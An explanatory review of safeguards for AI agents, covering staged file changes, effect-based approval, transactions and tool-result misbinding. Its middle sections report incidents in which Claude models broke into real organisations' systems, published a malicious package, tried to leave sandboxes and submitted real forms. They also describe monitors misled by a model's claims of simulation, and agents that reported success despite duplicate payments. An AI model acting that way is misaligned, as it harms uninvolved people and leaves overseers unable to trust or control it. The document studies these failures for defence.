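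A filter on command text might catch `rm -rf ~`, a notorious mistake, but it would miss the same deletion inside a script. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which is supposed to remove old build products and rebuild the program. It does that in one project, but in another the same command also deletes the source code and its history because of how that project defines `make clean`.

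A limit on the number of deletions would also protect Maria, without anyone having to judge what the command was for. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back local changes much as YoloFS does and cancels a clean-up command if it would delete more files than the policy allows. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in the researchers' test before any harm became permanent, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built those workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, so the result is weak evidence about other risks. In particular, a limit on the number of deletions would not stop a command from deleting a single file that the user needed.

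### Who should judge the changes

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. It accepted the changes in the other three, but YoloFS still held them for the user to reject. In one of those three, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the originals, which the agent took to be normal for a deployment. Without YoloFS, the same agent went ahead in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in one.

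They also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or searching a file. Claude Code completed 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced the average number of times it waited for the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. OpenAI's Codex, which runs commands in a sandbox first, did equally well, completing 100% with an average of 0.4 waits. These averages count only requests that held up the agent, not the user's review at the end. In a trial based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary filesystem except for an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

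Wu and colleagues object that YoloFS leaves the first judgement to the agent that proposed the command. Their own system, Caper, gives it to a separate model:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container (an isolated copy of a computer's software environment) in which the agent works.
2. It runs the proposed command there with the network disabled, records what the command does, and withholds the output from the agent.
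3. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, attempted connections and reads of protected data. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record.
4. The approving model compares the report with the user's task.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changed state and passes on the output. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

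To test this, they extended the YoloFS tasks to 102 dangerous ones, in which a tool deletes or overwrites a file that it should leave alone. They paired each with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. GLM-5.3-Flash was the agent in every task.

| System | Ended in harm | Completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | 17.6% | not applicable |
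| Claude Code's Auto Mode, which judges from text | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS, where the agent judges the changes | 35.3% | 22.5% | not applicable |
| Caper | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

With YoloFS, the agent reversed changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS because it appears to leave out the user's final review. It still supports the case for a separate judge, since an agent that has just run a command often sees nothing wrong with the result.

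Without the report of observed effects, the approving model let harm through in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model instead predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Prediction prevented harm at least as well as observation did, but observation let the approver tell when a command was safe. This matters because developers tend to switch off a check that blocks more than half of their legitimate work.

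Caper took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about the same as the approver without the report, and added about half a second for each command it allowed. It evaluates only shell commands, and only one run of each. A tool that behaves differently in a sandbox, or delays its damage, could get past it.

### Reading the code in advance

Caper needs a copy of the environment to try the command in, but many tools run on someone else's server. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) propose using such a tool's code to find out what it can do, then checking the details as it runs.

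They give the example of a tool whose description mentions only that it writes a file, while its code also sends usage statistics over the network. Their design would deal with it as follows:

1. Before anyone uses the tool, a program analyses the code and lists every kind of effect it could have. Here, the list would include writing files and sending data.
2. The developer wraps each operation that has an effect in its own small sandbox. A second analysis confirms that the developer has not missed any.
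3. When the agent proposes a call, software on the user's side compares the list with the policy for that request. If the policy permits the call, the software sends exact limits along with it, such as the one folder in which the tool may write.
4. The sandbox compares the actual path with those limits and blocks a write to any other folder.

Both parts are necessary because the path is usually unknown until the tool runs. In one scenario, a developer asked an agent to save a key in the current project's folder, and the agent guessed the wrong folder. Code analysis alone blocked both the correct and faulty versions of this task because it could not rule out a bad path. A single sandbox around the whole server also blocked both, because its fixed rules prohibited a shell settings change that the developer had requested. The combined design blocked only the faulty version, in this scenario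 and two others.

Three scenarios, replayed from recordings, show only that the idea can work. The prototype handles tools written in Rust, and the researchers expect the analysis to be much harder for Python and JavaScript. They also supplied the policies, and the sandbox could reject the wrong folder only because the policy already contained the right one.

### Effects that leave the machine

Staging works for local files because the software controls both the original and the copy, but it does not work for a database on another server. Caper stopped one command that would have dropped three tables, because the database was a file in the container and the report showed it shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. If a test suite tried to wipe a remote database, Caper would detect only an attempt to connect, which the disabled network would block. The tests would then fail without showing what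 they would have deleted.

Emails, payments and leaked passwords are even harder to reverse. On the SABER tasks, 21.2% of runs with YoloFS ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approval at all. The difference is about ten tasks out of 682 and may be chance, but YoloFS gave no overall protection on these tasks. Wu and colleagues explain that nobody can recall a password once an agent has sent it.

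For some outside actions, an agent can take a second action that makes up for the first, such as cancelling a booking. Database researchers call this remedy compensation, and a sequence of steps with such remedies a saga. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation is a separate operation that can also fail. It can also be unclear whether there is anything to compensate for, because an error message does not prove that the action had no effect. If a payment request times out after the bank has processed it, an agent that tries again pays twice. Recovery is harder when several agents work at once, because undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* notes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research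 on agents with lasting memory and state, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

The alternative is to delay the action. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats a group of tool calls as a transaction, so that the calls take final effect together or, as far as possible, not at all. The group might be an agent's calls to book a hotel, a flight and a car, and then email a confirmation.

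1. Atomix sends the three bookings to the providers immediately, because the agent can cancel them, and records how to do so.
2. It holds the email and gives the agent a notice that the message is in a queue.
3. Once the group of calls is complete, Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same bookings could still conflict with it.
4. If everything has succeeded, Atomix sends the email and treats the bookings as final. If the flight has failed, it cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

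In 500 trials, something went wrong that should have stopped the email, such as a failed tool or a timeout:

| Method | Emails sent anyway |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and repeating the steps | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email in the wrong category | 300 |

In 500 trials where an email should have gone out, every method also delivered it. Two older transaction methods matched Atomix's zero once the researchers had set them up for email, which took 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row of the table shows how much depends on how the developer categorizes each tool. Some limits are inherent to the approach. Other people can see a booking before Atomix cancels it, and the cancellation may incur a fee. If a transaction contains two emails and the second fails to send, Atomix cannot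 recall the first. The agent also receives a notice in place of the real reply, so it cannot use a payment's reference number, for example, until the payment has gone through.

Atomix holds back an email if the plan behind it fails, but it does not check whether the email is correct. If every booking succeeds and the message has the wrong Alex's address, Atomix will send it. The delay still helps because a developer could add a check just before the final step, such as asking the user or tracing where the address came from. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions made from its dashboard gives customers a similar chance to catch a mistake.

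### Telling wanted changes from unwanted ones

A list of changes shows what happened but not what the user wanted. This hardly matters in the example of Maria's home directory, because no user would want to lose 48,000 files when removing one. Nearly all the evidence for this view comes from similar cases, in which a command does what the user asked and something extra. In the extended YoloFS tasks, every harmful effect was a deletion or overwrite that the request did not call for.

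Many misdirected actions have no extra effects. If an agent edits version 3 of the launch plan when the user meant version 4, the list of changes shows one modified file called something like "launch plan", which is what the user expects to see. A reviewer would have to notice the version number, and the agent has already shown that it considers version 3 correct.

Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026), in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, describe the same difficulty in a device driver, the program through which an operating system controls a piece of hardware. In their example, the operating system requests a write to a disk starting at block 100, but the driver prepares to write the data at block 200. Block 200 exists, the data is correct and the driver has permission to use the disk, so every ordinary check succeeds. Catching the error requires comparing the prepared write with the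 original request before the write destroys the contents of block 200. They propose, but have not built, a small trusted program that would store the request and refuse any write that does not match it.

The comparison is simple for a driver because the request contains a block number. A user's request to change "the launch plan" is less exact. An effect check can confirm that the agent changed only one document, but to confirm that it was the right one, the check needs a settled target of the kind the confidence gate is meant to produce.

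### Approval fatigue

Developers often deal with such uncertainty by asking the user to approve each action, but users tire of this. In 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, approval was automatic, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, users could not make an informed decision from the prompt. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. According to Wu and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A person who approves requests that often probably does not study each one, though most of the commands may have deserved approval.

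Strict rules can lead users to turn protections off. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Asking about effects should help, because "delete 48,000 files in your home directory" is easier to judge than a line of code. YoloFS also replaces many small decisions with one review at the end. A program answered the prompts in the experiments, so they don't show whether people would read that review carefully. After a long session, the review could list hundreds of files, and a hurried user might accept it as readily as any other prompt.

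Caper avoids the problem by having a model review every command, but the quality of the review then depends on the model. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model, giving it the report of observed effects reduced the share of safe twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%. The report did not reduce harm, which occurred in 33.3% of the dangerous tasks with the report and 25.5% without it.

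## The view that the model should recognise the wrong environment

All the checks described so far depend on someone setting up the environment correctly. A token that covers only staging gives no protection if staging shares a database with the live site, and a sandbox gives none if someone has left it connected to the internet. The software then enforces its rules as designed while the agent works on the wrong systems. The model may be the only component that receives evidence of the error, such as real customers' names in data that should be invented. On this view, the model should recognise such signs and stop.

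### Judgement or separation

The best argument for relying on the model is that nobody can list every wrong environment in advance. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* compares the problem to lawmaking, which would be much easier if reasonable rules could cover all situations. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the instructions barred steps such as logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form and sent the Philadelphia police a message from an invented witness. Anthropic thinks the model was probably producing sample text. A person doing this job would have known without a rule that a police form is the wrong place for sample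 text.

The opposing argument is that separating test environments from live systems makes recognition unnecessary. If no route leads from one to the other, a model that confuses them does no harm, however careless it is. Developers can also test the separation before the agent starts, whereas they can only estimate how a model will judge a situation it hasn't yet faced.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's investigations of its own models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the most serious incidents as well.

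### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached another company's live systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

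The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. The internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environments.

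In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 made no headway against the simulated company in four runs, searched for anything else that belonged to it, and found the real website. It broke in and obtained several hundred rows of production data. This is the same kind of error as emailing the wrong Alex, because one name matched two objects and the agent acted on the one it could reach.

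In a different exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the company would install it. The registry was real, and 15 systems unconnected with the exercise installed the package before PyPI removed it.

The third incident began when a target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. An unreleased research model went looking for it, mistook unrelated computers nearby on the network for those of other participants, and broke into one of them.

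All three models came across signs that their targets were real, and they responded differently:

| Model, oldest first | What it wrote about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The website and its users are real | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Publishing on the real registry would be "NOT okay" | Concluded that the internet was simulated, and published |
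| Research model | This is a real company, outside the exercise | Stopped |

Mythos 5 concluded that somebody had staged the environment, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, which was correct.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The models had been told in the prompt that there was no internet, so they had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic had changed its mind by September, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still gave much the same explanation that month, that the model had believed false information it was accidentally given about its environment.

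### Biased reasoning and recklessness

In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and to recklessness, meaning that they were willing to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first review had missed.

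The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the tool results from its run one at a time to fresh copies of the same model, without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the evidence as real at only 1% of its steps. It could therefore recognise a real system, but rarely did so during the task.

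Anthropic also replayed the recorded run from chosen points after changing some of the text the model saw. Just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, stronger evidence that the system was real made the model more likely to write that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. With or without the stronger evidence, it continued acting outside the test environment in about 45% of replays. It stopped publishing by the original route only when a line explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of replays.

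It is unclear whether Mythos 5 was mistaken or in some sense recognised that the environment was real. When Anthropic asked whether it might be causing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 27% of answers when told they would stay private, and in 13% otherwise. Tools that interpret the model's internal activity gave weak signs of unstated doubt, but these tools can produce false explanations. Either way, a model's statement that it is in a simulation is poor evidence that it is in one.

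### A real target and an authorised one

Opus 4.7 instead tended to misjudge whether it had permission. When asked during its run whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time, but it also answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system. It reasoned that the site had the right name and was reachable from the exercise, so the organisers must have arranged it. But when Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model answered every time that nobody had.

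The replays confirmed that authorisation was what mattered:

| Added to the transcript | Share of replays with any action on the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% consisted of reading pages, without changing anything.

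A model can correctly identify a live system and still act on it, because many legitimate tasks involve live systems. This view therefore also requires the model to determine whether the particular system belongs to the task. Opus 4.7 raised that question without prompting in only 1.5% of replays.

### How reliable the one good outcome was

The research model's decision to stop was the most encouraging part of the July report. But when Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when they started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real.

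A low rate over ten actions could still mean that the model would probably stop before long. If each stretch of ten actions gave it a fresh and independent 5.5% chance, the chance of its having stopped after $n$ stretches would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^n$$

which passes one half at the thirteenth stretch, after 130 actions. But a model that has explained away one sign may well explain away the next. If its decisions were completely correlated, 94.5% of runs would never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth. Even the hopeful one leaves a lot of time for damage, given that the PocketOS deletion took a single request.

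The same model was far more likely to stop when Anthropic changed the instructions so that it could end a broken task with a command, without penalty. In every replay, it gave up within four turns of finding that its target had shut down. In the January incident, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the harness kept the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times, and in between broke into a third party's systems.

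### Whether newer models do better

Of the three models in the July incidents, the oldest continued knowingly and the newest stopped, which looked like progress. Anthropic warned at the time that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. They show that a model can describe a target as real and still continue, and that a model can stop without being told to, but they provide very little evidence about which model is better.

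Each model had a different exercise with different clues, and two of the three had only one run. If the three outcomes had been assigned to the models at random, they would have had a one in six chance of matching the order of the models' ages. The figure of 141,006 doesn't support the ranking either, because it counts runs in which internet access was possible, and a run in which a model noticed a live system and left it alone would not have appeared as an incident. The ranking also depends on what one counts as bad. By September, Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, the middle model, and gave Opus 4.7 some credit for accepting that its target was real.

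Replaying the same incident with several models is a fairer test, although each model then continues from another model's earlier actions. Just before the harmful step, Claude Mythos 5.1, one of the newest models, declined to proceed in roughly 75 to 85% of replays in all three incidents. Claude Opus 5 always declined in the PyPI incident but almost never did in the incident with the neighbouring computers. The much older Opus 4.6 declined about 85% of the time in that second incident.

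Anthropic also built new simulations. One was an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Another was a set of ordinary software tasks that could be completed only by testing or crossing the boundary of a sandbox.

| Model, roughly oldest first | Severe harm in the exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
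| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The rates in the second column improve fairly steadily apart from Mythos 5, but in the first column Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.6. The absolute rates are probably too high, since an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic examined Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 most closely, and whenever one of them caused severe harm in the exercise, it had correctly described the situation as at least partly fake. Any such test can show what a model does when it thinks nothing is real, but not how often it would think that about a real system.

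Two versions of Mythos 5 that shared the first half of their training provide better evidence that this judgement can be trained. One version then received more practice on tasks designed to teach boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. Its median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4 for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic had left an early set of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. The released model's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, and employees found the result much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving out the boundary tasks a mistake. Developers who use a confidence gate face a similar choice, because an agent that readily stops or asks is safer but more annoying to use.

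### The practice form

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a model confusing two environments when nobody had asked for an attack. An unreleased research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Search Engine Journal reports that the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, so the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* adds that this happened several times in the same evaluation.

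Anthropic did not name the agency. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports that an Anthropic agent submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, and that none was processed. This may be the same case, but the published accounts do not establish whether it is.

The instruction here clearly identified the practice copy, but the model substituted another object when that copy was missing. In the name collision, the January incident and the incident with the neighbouring computers, the agent similarly turned to a real system after failing to reach or make progress with the intended one. A harness could guard against this by ending the task when the target is missing, instead of leaving the model to find a replacement.

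In another test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Better judgement would have been of limited help, because the model could not see what came after the button until it pressed it. Using a copy of the form in which the button does nothing would prevent real submissions.

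### Checks before the run

Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new requirements for itself and its partners add several more layers.

The first is to test the isolation before every evaluation. By default, the only outside connection should be to the service that runs the model. The test has to cover every path, because the models in the July incidents got out in different ways. Opus 4.7's environment had direct access to the internet. Mythos 5 reached it using credentials it found inside the exercise, and the research model went through the machines it was supposed to attack. A test that tried to open an outside web page only from the agent's own machine could have passed in the last two cases. A thorough test would try from each machine the agent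 might control, using every credential in the environment. Anthropic also recommends having the model look for a way out beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access.

Anyone who invents a company for a test should also check whether a real one has the same name, or use a web address ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that it never leads to a public site. This would have prevented the collision even with the internet connected.

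The prompt should state which systems are in scope as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the network is misconfigured. If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access" and this is false, the model has a reason to treat the real internet as a simulation. Instructions also have less effect as the model takes more turns after reading them. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its scope immediately before a harmful step, the model stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the step, and it never stopped without a reminder. A harness could therefore repeat the boundaries before each risky call.

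Anthropic wants the keys for the model's own service kept outside the environment so the agent cannot get them. Separate credentials for test and live systems, like the staging-only tokens described earlier, also help, but only when a system requires credentials the agent lacks. They would not protect a public government form, which anyone can open, or the real company in the name collision, which had weaknesses that let Opus 4.7 in without a legitimate account.

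Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each exercise has a solution, since an agent with an impossible task tends to look elsewhere.

These measures would probably have prevented the July incidents, whatever the models concluded about their surroundings. But separation is not always possible. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately connected it. An agent that books flights or files real forms has to work on live sites, so the model or something monitoring it has to judge which sites belong to the task.

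### Watching the run

Anthropic now uses a classifier that looks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Anthropic, it reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents. After the October cases, the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards worked. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the detectors Anthropic then introduced blocked all of those cases in a test. Both results concern incidents Anthropic already knew about when it ran the tests, so they are weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds of mistake.

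Monitors that Anthropic had built for other purposes provide more independent evidence. The classifier behind Claude Code's Auto Mode, which reviews an agent's actions before they run, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. After being blocked, Opus 4.7 generally left the real company alone, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic doesn't use this classifier in security tests because it would flag too much legitimate work.

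A second monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the repeated statements in the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning would have failed with the research model, however. In that case, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written in its reasoning that it had caused harm, and the calls and results alone looked like an ordinary exercise. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and acting on either alarm, would have caught both incidents but produced more false alarms.

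## Whether a genuine tool result belongs to the current task

Tool-result misbinding is the use of a genuine, unaltered tool result in a task or state where it is not valid. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with an example in which an agent checks the status of order 1837. In an unrelated task, an agent has to cancel order 2941, but a fault in the surrounding software gives it the saved status of order 1837, so it cancels order 1837 instead.

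The result is accurate and came from the right order system. A filter against planted instructions would find nothing, and tracing the order number would lead to a trusted source. This is the first case in which the five views give conflicting advice. If the model can recognise a wrong environment, it should also be able to recognise a wrong order number, and the harness could pass results on. Those who want software to fix the address would reply that the harness can record which call produced each result, so the model doesn't need to guess.

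### Four kinds of misbinding

Zhi and colleagues write $C$ for the context in which an agent uses a result, including the task, the state of outside systems and how far the work has progressed. $\mathcal{B}(r, C)$ is 1 if result $r$ is valid in that context and 0 if not. A result from a source context $C_s$ is misbound when an agent uses it in a target context $C_t$ and

$$\mathcal{B}(r, C_s) = 1 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathcal{B}(r, C_t) = 0$$

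They distinguish four ways this can happen, illustrated here with invented examples about orders:

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | The result describes an object from another task | The status of order 1837 arrives in a task about order 2941 |
| Stale context | A permission, policy or state has changed since | An approved refund for order 2941 arrives after a manager has withdrawn the approval |
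| Repeated effect | The agent has already acted on the result | The approval arrives again after the refund has gone out |
| Wrong order | Results arrive in a different order from the events | "Approved" arrives after "cancelled", although the approval came first |

A misplaced result does harm only if it passes through four stages: it reaches the model (delivery), the model generates a wrong action, the software that carries out actions accepts that action, and the stored data ends up wrong. Zhi and colleagues measure each stage separately, so their results show where a failure starts and where a defence stops it.

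### How often models use the wrong result

ReplayBench first runs a source task normally to obtain a real tool result. Software stores the result unchanged and later delivers it to a target task that is waiting for a tool result. An independent program then reloads the sandbox's data and checks whether the data is correct.

The main test covers only the wrong-object type. It combines eight models, three frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and seven scenarios, such as email, banking and file sharing. Each of the 168 resulting configurations was run ten times. The average final-state error rate was 0.649, and in 64 configurations every trial ended in an error.

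| Model | Mean final-state error rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.967 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.943 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.876 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.843 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.719 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.610 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.219 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.019 |

The choice of model accounted for about 74% of the variation between configurations, and the choice of framework for less than 1%. None of the three frameworks offered much protection; their averages were between 0.607 and 0.686.

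These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the instructions encouraged a shortcut. In the email task that Zhi and colleagues reproduce, the user asks the agent to verify an attachment before sending it. The user adds that if verification is still in progress and the session already contains an approved object, "you may act now using that object_id". An agent that sends the wrong attachment is therefore doing something the user appeared to permit. The user presumably meant an approved object from the same task, and Opus 5 nearly always avoided the error. But the test doesn't show what the other models would do without that permission. It also doesn't show how often results are misplaced in practice, since the researchers misplaced one in every trial.

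Zhi and colleagues report an even higher average of 0.989 for the full benchmark of 19 scenarios and all four types, but only for GPT-5.5 in the LlamaIndex framework.

### Why a low score does not settle the matter

The performance of Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max seems to support leaving the decision to the model. In file sharing, Qwen3.8-Max made no wrong-object errors in any of the three frameworks, although the rate rose to 0.07 when the researchers extended one of these configurations from 10 trials to 30. (A later section covers what repeated trials can show.) But in the same scenario, it failed every trial of the other three types. The tool results in those trials concerned the right file, so comparing names could not have revealed a problem.

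Zhi and colleagues tested these three types with all eight models in the three frameworks, again only in file sharing. Of the 24 combinations of model and framework, 22 failed every trial with a stale context, 21 with a repeated effect and 21 with results in the wrong order. Opus 5 accounts for several of the exceptions, but it must have failed every stale-context trial in at least one of the three frameworks, because there were only two exceptions for that type. The same is true of wrong order, where one of the three exceptions was GPT-5.6 Sol.

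Whether a model notices a problem depends partly on the information it is given. In file-sharing trials, researchers gave GPT-5.5 a very old result, with or without fields giving its age and version. The model made an error in every trial without the fields and in 60% of trials with them. In another test, they changed the state of the file after its approval. GPT-5.5 made an error every time when it wasn't told that the authorisation had been revoked, and 20% of the time when a message told it so. In one of the errors it made despite this message, the model shared a policy draft without mentioning the revocation.

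GPT-5.5 also handled stray results unevenly across tasks. It ignored a stray calendar-check result in every email trial, but a stray payee-verification result led to an error every time in file sharing.

Resisting prompt injection did not prevent DeepSeek-V4-Pro from making errors when a stray tool result contained no injected instruction. In a matched comparison, the model made no final-state errors when researchers added an instruction to the stray result telling it to act on the wrong object, but it made an error in every trial when they left the result unaltered. In the email case they examined closely, the model identified and rejected the added instruction, but sent the wrong attachment when the instruction was absent.

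### When the agent can find out and when it cannot

Repeated effects provide the clearest evidence on how far better judgement could go. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied what agents do when a request such as a payment times out and they cannot tell whether it took effect. The test covered nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated services, and the prompt normally asked the agent to do everything exactly once. The results for the strongest models depended on what had happened to the request:

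| What happened | What the agent could learn by checking | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply was lost | That the action had taken effect | 0.5% |
| The request was still on its way | Nothing until it arrived | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Too late, because both had taken effect | 74% |

Judgement works well in the first row, where strong models checked before trying again. Weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of such runs.

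For the second row, Li proves that no amount of checking is enough. Suppose a payment request times out. In one case it is lost, and in another it reaches the bank ten minutes later. Until then, the agent sees the same empty payment record in both. If the agent always completes a lost payment within five minutes, it has to send a new request, so it will also send one when the original is late, and the bank will pay twice. A more capable model cannot tell the two cases apart, because the information does not exist yet. The agent can wait if it knows the longest possible delay, or it can leave the payment unresolved and ask someone. When Li gave some requests very long delays, even an hour of waiting per run prevented fewer duplicates than a small change to the services.

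With that change, the service accepts an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The service acts on each key at most once, so a delayed request and its retry together have only one effect. When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of runs, and the overall share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the runs that still had duplicates, the agent had sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it retried. When software attached the keys automatically, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once rose to 99%.

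Agents rarely reported the problem themselves. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent said that it had completed the task.

### Identifiers, tickets and epochs

A harness can keep similar records for tool results. Zhi and colleagues tested three methods in a gateway, which is software between the agent and its tools, without changing the model's prompt.

- **Call identifiers.** The gateway labels each call and its result with the same identifier. It passes a result on only if the identifier matches a call for which the current task is waiting. The status of order 1837 has the identifier of a call from another task, so the agent working on order 2941 never sees it.
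- **Single-use tickets.** Each result comes with a ticket that is valid for one action in one session. The agent may see a stray result and try to act on it, but the gateway rejects the action because the ticket belongs to another session or the agent has already used it.
- **State epochs.** The gateway keeps a counter for each object and raises it when, for example, somebody revokes an approval or completes an action. If an approval dates from epoch 4 and a manager then withdraws it, the object moves to epoch 5. The gateway rejects an action based on the old approval. This resembles the version number in a conditional write, which closes the check-to-use gap.

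The methods intervene at different stages, as the results show:

| Method | Stray result reached the model | Model attempted a wrong action | Gateway accepted it | Final-state errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call identifiers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Single-use tickets | 100% | 90–100% | 0% | 0% |
| State epochs | 100% | 80–100% | 0% | 0% |

Without a defence, 70 to 100% of trials in the same tests ended in errors. With tickets and epochs, the model attempted wrong actions at least as often, but the gateway stopped all of them.

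After each blocked attempt, the researchers turned the replay off and let the agent obtain a fresh result. None of the methods wrongly refused the legitimate action that followed. This result excludes trials in which this second phase did not finish, so it may miss some failures to recover.

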